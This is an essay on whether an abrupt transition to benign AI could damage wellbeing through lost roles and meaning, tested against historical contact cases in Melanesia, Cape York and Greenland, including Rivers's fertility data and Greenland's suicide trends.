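# Human wellbeing in a sudden transition to a world shaped by benign AI

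## The question, the argument and the measures of wellbeing

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them, and people who use AI to do harm. Fewer writers have asked what would happen to people if neither danger occurred. Benign AI here means AI that does what people intend, that nobody uses to cause a catastrophe, and whose material gains reach most people. An abrupt transition is a change in how most people live that takes years, not generations. Several writers fear that, even with benign AI, an abrupt transition could damage people's mental health, their communities and their sense that life has a point, and they cite earlier sudden changes as evidence.

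Some of the people who build AI expect the change to be fast. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) contains the text of an Oxford lecture about planning for the success of AI. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, and expected change on a scale nobody now alive has experienced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of a century of scientific and economic progress arriving in a decade.

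The harms at issue can occur even when AI systems behave as intended, nobody misuses them and nobody becomes poorer. They are easy to confuse with other harms. If an AI system pursues goals that its makers never intended and hurts someone, the cause is misalignment. If a criminal uses a well-behaved system to design a weapon, the cause is misuse. If a clerk loses a job to AI, cannot pay the rent and becomes depressed, poverty explains much of the depression and money would relieve it. But even if the clerk's income holds steady or doubles, the clerk may still be worse off, because nobody needs skills that took twenty years to learn, because the clerk's friends were at the office, or because the clerk's children see no reason to learn anything difficult.

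The line between benign and misaligned AI is not sharp. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined people who let an AI watch their every move and tell them what to do and say, and whose lives go well but lack freedom or any pride of accomplishment. Such an AI would always do what its user asked, so whether it counts as benign depends on whether "what people intend" means what they want at the moment or what they would endorse on reflection.

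### The argument in three premises

The historical case for worry rests on culture contact, the meeting of two societies with different ways of life, often unequal in power or technology. It has three premises:

1. Contact with a more capable society has harmed people even where the newcomers used no violence.
2. The harm came from the loss of roles, standing and meaning, and not only from disease, dispossession or coercion.
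3. Benign AI would set the same cause to work.

Historical cases can test the first two premises, but establishing the third requires a separate argument that AI, which arrives without settlers, would take the same things out of people's lives.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about causes. If measles and the seizure of land account for all the harm that followed contact, the comparison gives no reason to fear benign AI, which brings neither. Losing a role might also be a real cause that does little on its own, and does serious damage only to people who are already sick, hungry or under foreign rule. Three kinds of evidence would support the stronger claim that losing a role does serious damage by itself. One is harm in places that had no epidemic and kept their land. Another is harm that falls hardest on the people whose standing rested on the displaced skills. The third is that,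 among equally poor and equally exposed communities, those that kept their own institutions fared better than those that lost them.

Selection bias will probably also lead a reader who collects famous cases of contact to overestimate how often contact ends badly. Societies that break down attract missionaries, officials and anthropologists, who write about them, while those that take up the sewing machine and carry on leave fewer records.

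### From a report for NASA to essays about AI

The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers proposed in 1922 that a people can lose the will to live, to explain falling populations in Melanesia. The best-known application of this idea to a superior intelligence came in 1960, in research on the social effects of space activity that NASA commissioned from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) interviewed more than 200 people for *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs*, which covered weather satellites, communications and the space industries. Extraterrestrial life took up about two of its 186 pages, according to the Brookings Institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*.

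Those two pages made the report famous. In the summary, Michael and colleagues wrote that societies sure of their own place in the universe had disintegrated "when confronted by a superior society", while others had survived, though changed. The main text gives a different cause. Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life* reprints a long passage from it, in which the societies broke down because they had to associate with unfamiliar peoples who held "different ideas and different life ways", and the survivors usually suffered changes in their values, attitudes and behaviour. The argument about AI relies on the summary's version, in which the damage comes from meeting a superior society.

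The passage is weak evidence, since it refers to "anthropological files" without naming any society in them. Michael and colleagues were proposing research, not presenting a finding. In their notes, they called for a comparative study of how societies had responded to technologically advanced ones, adding that some had thrived, some had endured and some had died. They also speculated that scientists and engineers might take the discovery of superior beings hardest of all groups, because their professions are associated with the mastery of nature, and this still seems plausible.

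*The True Danger of AI*, a 2026 essay on the technology website HackerNoon, gives the fullest recent statement of the comparison. It draws on the experience of the Inuit and other Indigenous peoples of the Americas after contact with industrial goods. In its account, a teenager with a scoped rifle outperformed the best hunter, factory goods made the finest carving look crude, and antibiotics worked better than the healer. The essay claims that the most skilled people lost confidence first, and that suicide, addiction and falling birth rates followed. It argues that a universal basic income would not help against AI, because people want to matter as well as consume.

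The essay states both historical premises in their strongest form, including the claim that loss of purpose came before population decline and made it worse. It credits this to historians and anthropologists without naming any. That order of events is doubtful for much of the Americas, where epidemics often arrived before the settlers, and antibiotics came into general use only in the 1940s, generations after most of the deaths. The essay also treats low birth rates in rich countries as an early stage of the same decline, but fertility in many of those countries fell below replacement level in the 1970s, when no machine could outperform a lawyer or an illustrator. The essay still offers a clear hypothesis about mechanism, which is that people who measure themselves against a rival they cannot match stop valuing what they do.

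The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a different mechanism in *Radical Hope* (2006), his book about the Crow, a people of the American West. It starts from a remark by the Crow chief Plenty Coups about the years after the buffalo disappeared: "After this nothing happened." According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lear sees Crow life as centred on hunting and on the warfare that protected the hunting grounds. A warrior won honour by planting a stick in the ground before an enemy and defending it to the death. Once the Crow lived on a reservation, without buffalo or intertribal war, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but the act no longer meant anything, so he could not even fail at winning honour this way. Women and children could not fall back on some other part of life either, since names, dances, prayers and mourning all referred to war. *Comments on Jonathan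 Lear’s Radical Hope* contrasts this with the defeats of Athens and of the American Confederacy, which were devastating but left people with a world in which their actions still made sense.

Being outclassed at an activity is a different harm from losing the way of life that made it meaningful. A hunter with a bow beside a boy with a rifle can still hunt and feed people, while the Crow warrior has lost the activity itself. AI might cause either harm, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The Crow case is also a poor test of whether lost meaning does harm without coercion, because the United States government had pressed the Crow onto the reservation. It does show that a people could lead their own recovery. Plenty Coups interpreted a dream as a promise that the Crow would survive if they learned by watching others. Guided by it, he led them into farming, sent young people to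 universities and took delegations to Washington that kept large territories for the Crow.

Another version of the comparison involves electronic media. The newsletter essay *Dear Ezra Klein* discusses the work of the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter, who thought that the sudden arrival of mirrors, tape recorders, radio and film had changed the surroundings of Papuan peoples as completely as a move to New York City would have. On Carpenter's account, exposure to these technologies was enough to cause the change, without anyone outdoing the Papuans at anything.

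Optimists draw on the same history. Lederman (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, quotes Amodei's suggestion that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting, and a similar remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about how modern jobs would look to a subsistence farmer. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, sides more with the optimists than the pessimists, though with regret. Lederman argues that work that meets other people's needs is good in itself, and that its end would be a real loss. But Lederman also argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that it is somewhat narcissistic to mourn the end of disease and need because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

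The optimists are right that people whose distant ancestors hunted find purpose without hunting, but this compares one settled way of life with another. It reveals little about the hunters who were forty when the hunting stopped, who are the subject of the contact argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is also about a settled state, and doesn't show how a population would fare on the way there. Bostrom imagines a world that has solved its practical and political problems, and distinguishes the redundancy of human labour from a deeper kind, in which even exercise, study and raising children lose their practical point because technology delivers the results more reliably. Bostrom still finds a good deal to live for, including pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake and purposes that people set themselves.

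Amodei addresses the transition more directly. The last part of *The Adolescence of Technology* assumes that people have dealt with misaligned AI, misuse and lost jobs, then lists what might still go wrong because progress is so rapid. One concern is human purpose. Amodei believes that people do not need to be the best at something to find meaning, and that society has to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worth something. He says society might not handle this transition well, but does not estimate how likely failure is or how long breaking the link would take.

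### Anomie and acculturative stress

Two older theories predict harm from rapid change, including welcome change. In *Suicide* (1897), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim described anomie, a state in which shared rules no longer guide what people want or expect. Durkheim reasoned that human desires have no natural limit, so society sets one through a shared sense of what people in each position can reasonably hope for. An economic crash pushes people below the position they have learned to live in, while a boom lifts them above it. In a boom, the old limits no longer apply and new ones take time to form, so people want more than they can get.

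Durkheim therefore expected suicide to rise in good times as well as bad, and gave figures for both. In Vienna the number of suicides rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, after the financial crash of 1873. In Italy, where unification brought growing trade and rising wages, suicides increased by 36 percent between 1871 and 1877. Poor regions such as Ireland and Calabria had very few suicides, which Durkheim took as a sign that poverty protects people by keeping their expectations low.

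Durkheim's claim about booms has not held up as a rule for ordinary business cycles. *Impact of Business Cycles on US Suicide Rates, 1928–2007* (Luo, Florence and colleagues, 2011) found that suicide generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions. The Italian figures are also hard to interpret, because a new state that is building its statistical offices will record deaths that earlier officials missed. In *The Social Meanings of Suicide* (1967), Jack Douglas argued more broadly that official counts reflect how local officials classify deaths. Still, an upswing of a few years is a much smaller change than the remaking of a country. Durkheim may still be right about changes large enough to unsettle what people think they deserve, and a sudden, widely shared AI windfall would be one.

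Acculturative stress is psychological strain attributed to adapting to another culture. The Canadian psychologist John Berry developed the concept from the 1970s on, in work with Indigenous peoples, immigrants and refugees. In his account, whether contact leads to illness depends on whether people entered into it by choice, how the larger society treats them, whether they choose to keep their own culture, and whether they choose to take part in the other one. Berry expected people who do both, which he called integration, to fare best, and people who manage neither, whom he called marginalised, to fare worst.

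The evidence for that ranking is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst (2021), in *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis*, pooled the available studies. In studies that measured everything at one time, integration was associated with slightly better adjustment, but the strength of the association varied greatly between studies. In studies that followed the same people over time, people's approach to the two cultures hardly predicted how well they adjusted later. Perhaps people who are already doing well find it easier to belong to two cultures. The result weakens the case for advising individuals to adopt a particular attitude towards a new culture. It doesn't show whether contact itself does harm, because everyone in the studies was living through it.

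### What the measures record

"Wellbeing" covers several things that researchers measure in different ways.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Daily mood | People report their feelings several times a day, or recall yesterday's | A pleasant day can sit inside a life the person regrets |
| Life satisfaction | People rate their life overall, usually from 0 to 10 | Answers shift with expectations and with whom people compare themselves to |
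| Eudaimonic wellbeing (the sense that one's life has purpose, growth and autonomy) | People answer questions on each of these | The questions carry one culture's idea of a good life |
| Mental illness | Clinicians interview a sample, or researchers count diagnoses | Counts of diagnoses go up when a clinic opens |
| Suicide | Officials register causes of death | Some deaths go down as accidents, and numbers in small places jump about |
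| Mortality | Officials register all deaths | Medicine can lengthen lives that people find empty |

Small populations are a severe problem in the classic cases. A town of 5,000 people with a suicide rate of 20 per 100,000 has one suicide a year on average. A second death in a year doubles the rate, and a year with none brings it to zero.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) compares 132 countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries more often said their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Oishi and Diener attributed the difference in meaning largely to religion. Suicide rates were higher in the rich countries. A government's judgment of whether getting rich had gone well could therefore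 depend on which of these it measured.

Suicide and total mortality can also move in opposite directions. *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (Ruhm 2000) studied American states from 1972 to 1991. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, total mortality fell by about half a percent, partly because fewer people died on the roads, but suicide rose by about 1.3 percent. *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (Stevenson and Wolfers 2009) found that American women's reported happiness had fallen since the 1970s, both in absolute terms and relative to men's. Over the same period, their pay and legal rights improved and their suicide rate fell. One reading is that women came to expect more and judged their lives by a higher standard. If so, the lower scores do not show that their lives got worse, and the same doubt would apply to scores collected during an AI transition.

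### Cohorts, confounding and group averages

A cohort effect is a difference that follows people born in the same years throughout their lives. It matters for abrupt change because the same event reaches people at different ages. In *Children of the Great Depression* (1974) and later work, the sociologist Glen Elder compared Californians born around 1920 with others born near the end of that decade. Boys who were young children when their families lost income did worse than those who were already adolescents and could help with paid work. An average over the whole population would have hidden the difference. Cohort effects are also hard to isolate, since a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. If twenty-year-olds in 1980 are doing badly, the cause may lie in being twenty, in living in 1980 or in having been born in 1960, and these causes cannot be separated using a single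 survey.

Confounding occurs when a third factor causes some or all of an apparent link between two others. It is common when societies come into contact. Ships that brought steel and cloth often brought influenza and alcohol too, and a government, a school and a new religion might follow within a few years. Despair in the next decade could come from any of these. Researchers can separate the effects more easily when one change arrives without the others, or reaches similar communities at different times, but such cases are rare.

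Even a clean comparison between communities may be a poor guide to the people in them. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (William Robinson, 1950) gave the standard demonstration, using the American census of 1930. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals, however, the foreign-born were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, with a correlation of about 0.12. The difference arose because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Durkheim's work on religion has the same weakness, since higher suicide rates in Protestant provinces do not prove that the people who killed themselves were Protestants. If suicide rises in the towns that adopt AI fastest, the people who die may be those whose work it took over, or neighbours who never did such work, and only records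 of individuals could show which.

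## Two early anthropological cases: Melanesia and the Yir Yoront

In 1922 W. H. R. Rivers proposed that a people could lose the will to live. He was a doctor and psychologist who had turned to anthropology, and he had individual records for nearly everyone on one small Pacific island. In 1908 he and a colleague, Arthur Hocart, spent several months in the Solomon Islands, mostly on Simbo, which Europeans then called Eddystone Island. Rivers returned in 1914 to Melanesia, the arc of islands running from New Guinea to Fiji, and during the First World War he treated British officers for shell shock.

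Observers at the time agreed that the islands' populations were shrinking. In the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu), a missionary estimated that the community of Vulua had once numbered at least 200. Twenty years later only a handful remained, with hardly any children. In *The Psychological Factor*, Rivers (1922) set out to explain such losses. His essay is the first detailed case for the second premise of the contact argument, that losing roles and meaning is harmful in itself.

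### Rivers's argument

Rivers acknowledged that Europeans had brought deadly diseases, including measles, dysentery, and probably tuberculosis and influenza. He also blamed alcohol, firearms and the labour trade, which took young people away to plantations. He added European clothes, which islanders wore until they fell apart, and thick-walled houses that let in little air. But he considered these only the immediate causes of death, and thought they killed so many people because the islanders had lost interest in living.

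He had two reasons for thinking so. Long-term residents repeatedly told him of islanders who seemed healthy, fell slightly ill and died within days. He was also convinced that Melanesians could die merely from believing that a sorcerer had chosen them as a victim. If a belief could kill someone who wanted to live, he reasoned, people who no longer cared whether they lived would have little resistance to any illness. The residents' stories are poor evidence, because people with no immunity to an imported disease can also die quickly.

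Rivers blamed the loss of interest on officials and missionaries who banned customs without finding out what part they played in people's lives. His main example was head-hunting. The people of Simbo needed human heads to offer to ancestral ghosts when they built a chief's house, made a new canoe or held a chief's funeral. A raid lasted a few weeks and the fighting often a few hours, but the preparations took years. Custom required new canoes for each expedition, and building them took many months. Rites and feasts accompanied the work, and the feasts gave people a reason to grow more food and breed more pigs. When the British government stopped the raids, all of this lost its purpose. Im Thurn (1922), in *Essays on the Depopulation of Melanesia*, added that head-hunting had been a man's only way to prove his manhood and win a wife. The loss resembles the one Lear described among the Crow.

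The strongest part of the essay is its use of family trees. Islanders could name their relatives across many branches, and Rivers checked one person's account against another's until he had a fairly complete record of Simbo. He sorted the marriages into three generations and counted the children.

| Generation on Simbo | Marriages | Children | Children per marriage | Childless marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
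| Two generations before 1908 | 207 | 447 | 2.2 | 19.4% |
| One generation before | 295 | 379 | 1.3 | 46.1% |
| Present in 1908 | 110 | 72 | 0.7 | 52.7% |

The youngest couples had not finished having children, so Rivers set aside about 9 percent of their marriages as doubtful and warned that the rise to 52.7 percent might be illusory. This problem does not affect the much larger rise between the two older generations. He had only scattered samples from Vella Lavella, a bigger island nearby, but they showed childlessness rising from 12.1 percent in the oldest generation.

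Simbo was important to Rivers because he believed the usual causes of population decline were missing there. He found no record of a severe epidemic, and tuberculosis and dysentery did not seem especially active. The island had never had a white missionary, and people still wore their own dress and lived in their own kind of house. They drank little alcohol, and few had left to work on plantations. Both main venereal diseases were present, but he thought they had done no great damage. He concluded that people were choosing not to have children. Melanesians knew several ways to induce abortion and used other methods they believed prevented conception. He reported them asking why they should have children "only to work for the white man".

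Rivers also pointed to two kinds of place where the population was holding up. In some districts, Europeans had never arrived, or the inhabitants had fought off punitive expeditions and still thought themselves a match for the invader. In others, people had taken up Christianity with enthusiasm, and their numbers were growing again after an initial fall. A man on the Christian island of Makura who had married about seventy years earlier had fourteen great-grandchildren, with more likely to come. A man of Vulua who had married about eighty years earlier had fifteen grandchildren but only three great-grandchildren, all three of whom married but had no children. He thought the thriving communities all had an absorbing interest in life, whether it came from the old religion or the new one.

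### Pigs' heads and canoe races

Rivers then asked whether officials could have ended the killing and kept the rest of the custom. He argued that people elsewhere seemed to have replaced human victims with animals, and that officials who understood head-hunting, and had some sympathy with the people who practised it, could have persuaded them to offer pigs' heads instead. This is an early proposal for a buffer, a measure that reduces the harm from a change without slowing it.

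A pig's head might satisfy the ghosts, but it would not give people a reason to build canoes, so Rivers suggested adding canoe races to the ceremonies and encouraging people to use canoes for fishing and trade. He expected European boats to replace the local design, and thought they would probably sustain people's interest about as well. He insisted that the new practices should grow out of the islanders' own institutions, and that nobody should impose them without the islanders' consent.

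Rivers did not think paid work would be enough. Islanders earned money by drying coconuts, which took little time and held little interest for them, and he thought plantation labour was no better. He wanted them to share in running the industries of their islands, as a company in the Torres Strait was trying to arrange. He expected Christianity to do the most to restore people's interest in life, partly because he doubted that anyone except missionaries would make the necessary sacrifices.

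He proposed the pigs' heads in hindsight, years after the government had stopped the raids, so nobody tried the idea, and it's hard to guess how it would have gone. Islanders built war canoes because they believed their ancestors required heads and that something real depended on the outcome. A canoe race that officials introduced to keep up morale might have come to matter just as much, or it might have remained a pastime.

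### Gonorrhoea

Simbo is a good test of the hypothesis only if Rivers was right that venereal disease had done little harm there, and he had no reliable way of knowing. Many men and most women with gonorrhoea have no symptoms, as Szreter notes in the *Introduction* to *The Hidden Affliction* (2019), a collection of studies on sexually transmitted infections and infertility. The infection can still block a woman's fallopian tubes, or the tube in which a man's sperm matures, leaving either sterile. A doctor could live on an island for months, see few sick people, and not realise that many couples there could not conceive.

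Bayliss-Smith (2019), in *Population Decline in Island Melanesia*, argues that this is what happened. He accepts that Rivers's family trees establish a high rate of childlessness, but finds the evidence for a psychological cause weak. In his account, sexually transmitted infections, above all gonorrhoea, led to miscarriages, stillbirths and sterility. Sailors, whalers and traders brought the infections during the nineteenth century. The population of the two islands probably began to fall before 1850, and fell faster in the 1880s and 1890s.

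These dates are a serious problem for Rivers, because a ban on head-hunting that came at the end of the century can't explain much of the largest rise in childlessness in his table. Charles Woodford became resident commissioner, the senior British official in the islands, in 1896, according to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Demography*. By then the middle generation in the table must have had most of its children, and the rise had already occurred.

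Rivers's own figures also fit sterility somewhat better than reluctance. Many more couples had no children at all, but among those who had any, the average number fell only from about 2.7 in the oldest generation to about 2.4 in the next. If a general loss of hope had put people off having children, most families would probably have become smaller. This evidence is only suggestive, since some couples may have decided to have no children, and gonorrhoea can also make a woman sterile after her first child.

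On Simbo and Vella Lavella, custom allowed a good deal of sexual freedom before marriage, which helped infections to spread. The people of Malaita and Guadalcanal insisted on virginity at marriage, and Szreter reports that Bayliss-Smith found high and stable birth rates there throughout the period of contact. Rivers might have replied that Malaita was one of his exceptions, because many of its people kept their own religion and resisted the government into the 1920s. But less disease could also explain both of his exceptions, since people who kept Europeans out also kept out many of their diseases, and missionaries brought rules about sex along with the new faith.

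Medical evidence from another island is harder to dispute. In the early 1950s Roy Scragg, a doctor, studied the shrinking population of Tabar, in what is now Papua New Guinea. According to Szreter, Scragg took medical histories, examined semen under a microscope and X-rayed women's fallopian tubes. He found very high rates of blocked tubes and male sterility. The childless men were still desperate for heirs and sought out young partners, which spread the infection further. On Yap, in Micronesia, antibiotics became available after 1946. *Divorce Remarriage Fertility in Micronesian Population* (Hagaman, 1974) reports that they eliminated the widespread genital infections there and that fertility then rose.

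The historian Judith Bennett partly defends Rivers in *The Ethnographic Experiment* (2014), Edvard Hviding and Cato Berg's edited book about the 1908 expedition. She points out that he recognised disease and alcohol as causes, and thinks that states of mind may have affected people's health more than a strict division between mind and body allows. That is possible, and would affect deaths more than births. Bayliss-Smith suspects that the war influenced Rivers's thinking. He told the University of Cambridge that Rivers seems to have come to see the islanders as victims of something like shell shock.

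Around 1930 another anthropologist, Ian Hogbin, similarly attributed the falling population of Ontong Java, a Polynesian atoll in the Solomons, partly to the islanders' acceptance of extinction. Ulijaszek's *Population Change, Social Reproduction and Local Understandings of Fertility in Melanesia* summarises a later analysis by Bayliss-Smith, who found that introduced disease, especially malaria, was largely enough to explain the decline.

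None of these populations died out. Simbo's decline lasted until the middle of the twentieth century, decades after Rivers wrote, and Ulijaszek reports that it reversed largely because health programmes reduced the death rate. The first census of the Solomon Islands, in 1931, counted 94,066 people, and the 2009 census counted 515,970. The western district, which includes Simbo and Vella Lavella, grew from 8,474 to 76,649, according to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia. Most islanders also became Christian during the twentieth century, so Rivers could have attributed some of the recovery to new interests.

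Simbo is no longer a sound example of a people dying out because their lives had lost purpose. Rivers made the best-documented argument that a loss of purpose lowers birth rates, a claim the HackerNoon essay repeats, but his argument has not held up.

The islanders may still have been unhappy. Rivers wrote that nobody could live on Simbo for long without noticing how much zest had gone out of people's lives. He was a careful observer, but he hadn't known the island before the ban, and he didn't measure anyone's mood or mental health. If he was right about the gloom, unexplained childlessness may have caused some of it. The ban also benefited people whom he mentions only in a footnote. Raiders from Simbo and the neighbouring islands had killed or driven out much of the population of Isabel, an island to the east, and by the 1920s its population was growing again.

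His description of how one practice supported others is still useful. The canoes, feasts, gardens and pigs all depended partly on the raids, so banning a few weeks of violence also removed a reason for years of peaceful work. That seems right whatever caused the low birth rate. However, this case involves a government ban, and supporting the contact argument also requires cases in which people lost roles without one.

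### Steel axes on Cape York

The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 on Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia with the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal groups, who still lived by hunting and gathering on their own land. His article *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952, reprinted 1960) became a standard text on the unintended effects of technology. The steel axes worked better than the stone ones, and people were glad to have them.

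Sharp began with the stone axe, which only men made and owned. The stone came through a chain of trading partners from quarries about 400 miles to the south, and Yir Yoront men traded spears tipped with stingray barbs for it. Partners met at large dry-season gatherings, where initiation ceremonies were also held, so men had both practical and religious reasons to attend. Women used axes more than men did because they collected the firewood, but a woman had to borrow one from her husband or another male relative. Young men borrowed from their elders. These everyday loans helped maintain the authority of older men over women and the young.

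Anglican missionaries then began giving steel axes to women and young people as well as to men, as rewards for those they approved of and as holiday presents. A woman with her own axe no longer had to ask for one. Many older men distrusted the missionaries and stayed away, so they had no steel axes and sometimes had to borrow from the women and young men who had once borrowed from them. Men who could get steel from the mission had less need of partners who supplied stone. Sharp thought this weakened the partnerships and made the gatherings less important and less exciting. He saw little benefit in return, remarking that people used the time they saved to sleep.

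Much of the damage to the older men's authority came from how the missionaries distributed the steel axes, rather than from the quality of the tool. If the missionaries had given axes only to senior men, women and young men would still have had to borrow them, although the trade in stone would have suffered either way.

Sharp also thought that the axes threatened people's beliefs. Each Yir Yoront clan had its own totems, which included animals, weather and tools, and myths explained how each totem belonged to that clan. The stone axe had a place in this scheme, but no myth accounted for the steel axe or the many other European goods arriving. Because the myths also connected each clan to its land, Sharp believed that one unexplained object could weaken the whole structure. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that people would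 abandon their totemic beliefs and become anxious, and perhaps practise more sorcery or become withdrawn and apathetic. He thought missionaries would then have an opportunity to help build new beliefs.

The axes were gifts from the missions, but there had been violence in the region. *Of Acts and Axes* (Taylor, 1984) reports that a party of armed stockmen killed at least 30 Aboriginal people near the Mitchell River in the 1860s, though Sharp's informants did not remember it seventy years later. By Sharp's time, cattle stations occupied much of the surrounding country. But the people he studied had kept their land, in a reserve set aside by the Queensland government, so the case is closer to benign AI than Simbo was.

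### Edward River a generation later

The Australian anthropologist John Taylor read Sharp's article as a student and went to find out what had become of the Yir Yoront. He did fieldwork between 1968 and 1975, and again in 1988, at Edward River, a settlement that began as an Anglican mission in 1938 and had about 280 people in 1968. At first sight, its history supported Sharp's prediction. By 1967 the missionaries had baptised some 270 people, and the congregation seemed enthusiastic.

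Taylor (1988) found in *Goods and Gods* that the old beliefs had survived. Church attendance fell sharply soon after the state government took over the settlement in 1967. Adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and people who went into the bush still introduced newcomers to the spirits of each place. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

People had added Europeans to their myths. In one story that Taylor recorded, God gives the ancestors guns, books and pencils, but they find the letters too hard and hand everything back except their spears. In an older myth, two brothers set fire to a grass hut full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor heard, those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people, and those who were charred became the ancestors of other groups. People identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a figure who lived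 in the sky. They did not feel that every new thing needed a local explanation. When Taylor asked about the myth for feral pigs, a man said there must be one somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white man.

They also invented ceremonies, including one to make a dead person's house fit to live in again. People used to abandon a shelter after a death, but they could not abandon the permanent houses that the government built in the 1960s. The ceremony included a feast, dances in the style of the Torres Strait Islanders, and pieces of the old initiation dances. Rivers had proposed a similar substitution with the pigs' heads, but here the people designed it themselves.

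Taylor thought that Sharp had misunderstood what totems were for. Sharp had recorded more than 220 of them for one clan of about 40 people, and took them to be part of a catalogue of everything in the world, which a new object could upset. In Taylor's view, a totem was a label for an event in a myth at a particular place, and its main use was to justify a clan's claim to its land. An axe without a myth did not threaten that claim. Taylor saw the anxiety of the 1930s as a short-lived problem of getting a regular supply of European goods. People solved it by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission. The people of Manus, north of New Guinea, made a similarly deliberate choice on a larger scale after the Second World War.

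Taylor's follow-up has limits. Most people at Edward River came from groups other than the Yir Yoront, because many Yir Yoront lived at an older mission to the south. Sharp, however, had studied all the main groups on the reserve and used "Yir Yoront" as a convenient name for them. Taylor also did not measure how people felt in the years when the axes arrived. An older man who lost his standing in 1930 may have suffered for the rest of his life, even if his grandsons later owned axes in the old way. Some of what Sharp feared for did disappear. People held the last full initiation ceremony in 1946, although the move to a settled village could explain that as easily as the decline of the stone trade.

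Sharp's prediction of cultural collapse was therefore wrong, at least at Edward River. His account of the loans is still credible evidence that a useful gift can shift authority from older people to younger ones and from men to women. Whether that shift counts as harm depends on whom one asks. A woman who no longer had to borrow an axe gained some independence, but Sharp's account includes little about what women thought of the change.

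Edward River had serious problems even though the old beliefs survived. By 1988 Taylor was describing rape, neglect of children and old people, widespread alcohol abuse, and fights that often ended in killings. He did not try to explain these problems, but his thesis describes a change that may have contributed. In the mission's first years, residents built the houses and hunted for much of the food. Rations and then wages gradually replaced that work, a bell set the working day, and Taylor judged that the residents had become almost totally dependent on the mission's staff. The state government later added modern houses and full-time jobs, saying it aimed to make Edward River an ordinary country town, but outsiders still managed the town in the 1980s. This loss of control is a more likely cause of the problems than the axes, which had arrived two generations earlier, though Taylor did not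 test either explanation.

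## Greenland: rapid modernization by a welfare state

The residents of Edward River lost control of their town as it modernised, but Taylor had no figures on their mental health. Greenland went through a similar change on a larger scale, and clergy and doctors there recorded causes of death for most of the twentieth century. In 1950 Denmark set out to raise its colony to a modern standard of living. Settlers did not take the land, and nearly everyone went on speaking Greenlandic. People soon lived much longer, but within forty years Greenland had one of the highest suicide rates in the world.

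### The plan of 1950

Before the Second World War, outsiders could enter Greenland only with official permission. Most of its Inuit population lived in small settlements, hunting seals and fishing. When Germany occupied Denmark, the United States took over supplying the island, and Greenlanders encountered many new goods. After the war they wanted development, and they and the Danish government agreed to work for it, according to the official inquiry into contraception in Greenland, *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991* (Jensen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025).

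A Danish commission published the plan in six volumes. It wanted to replace hunting and barter with a money economy built on commercial cod fishing. Fish plants needed many workers in one place, and hospitals, schools and old people's homes were easier to provide in towns, so the commission proposed to gather people in fewer and larger settlements. It ruled out forcing people to move, and instead recommended propaganda and putting new buildings, such as hospitals, only in places that seemed to have a future.

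A medical expedition had judged most Greenlandic homes unfit to keep, so the plan also called for modern houses, sewers, running water and electricity. In 1953 Greenland stopped being a colony and became a Danish county. Many people moved from villages to towns. *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015) reports that the share of people living in villages with fewer than 500 residents fell from 68 percent in 1951 to 15 percent in 2010. Danes directed the programme and did much of the skilled work. Their share of the population rose from 4.4 percent in 1950 to a peak of 19 percent in 1975, according to *Health Aspects of Colonization and the Post-Colonial Period in Greenland* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2016).

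Health improved greatly. In 1950 life expectancy was 32 years for men and 37.5 for women, compared with about 70 and 73 in Denmark. Tuberculosis caused about a third of all deaths, and 15 percent of babies died before their first birthday. Jensen and colleagues report that by 1960 tuberculosis caused 5 percent of deaths and child mortality had more than halved. *Season of birth is different in Inuit suicide victims* (Björkstén and Bjerregaard, 2015) gives life expectancy around 1980 as 58.4 years for men and 67.5 for women. Statistics Greenland puts mortality among children born in 2018 at just under 10 per 1,000.

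### Suicide since 1901

The table shows suicides among people born in Greenland. The figures up to 1969 come from Bjerregaard and Larsen, and the later ones come from *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023).

| Period | Suicides per year | Rate per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 1951–1959 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
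| 1960–1964 | 4.6 | 14.4 |
| 1965–1969 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| 1970–1974 | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| 1975–1979 | 19.0 | 46.9 |
| 1980–1984 | 42.0 | 100.0 |
| 1985–1989 | 53.6 | 120.5 |
| 1990–1994 | 48.0 | 101.6 |
| 1995–1999 | 50.2 | 102.4 |
| 2000–2004 | 47.2 | 94.7 |
| 2005–2009 | 42.2 | 83.7 |
| 2010–2014 | 44.4 | 88.2 |
| 2015–2018 | 40.8 | 81.3 |

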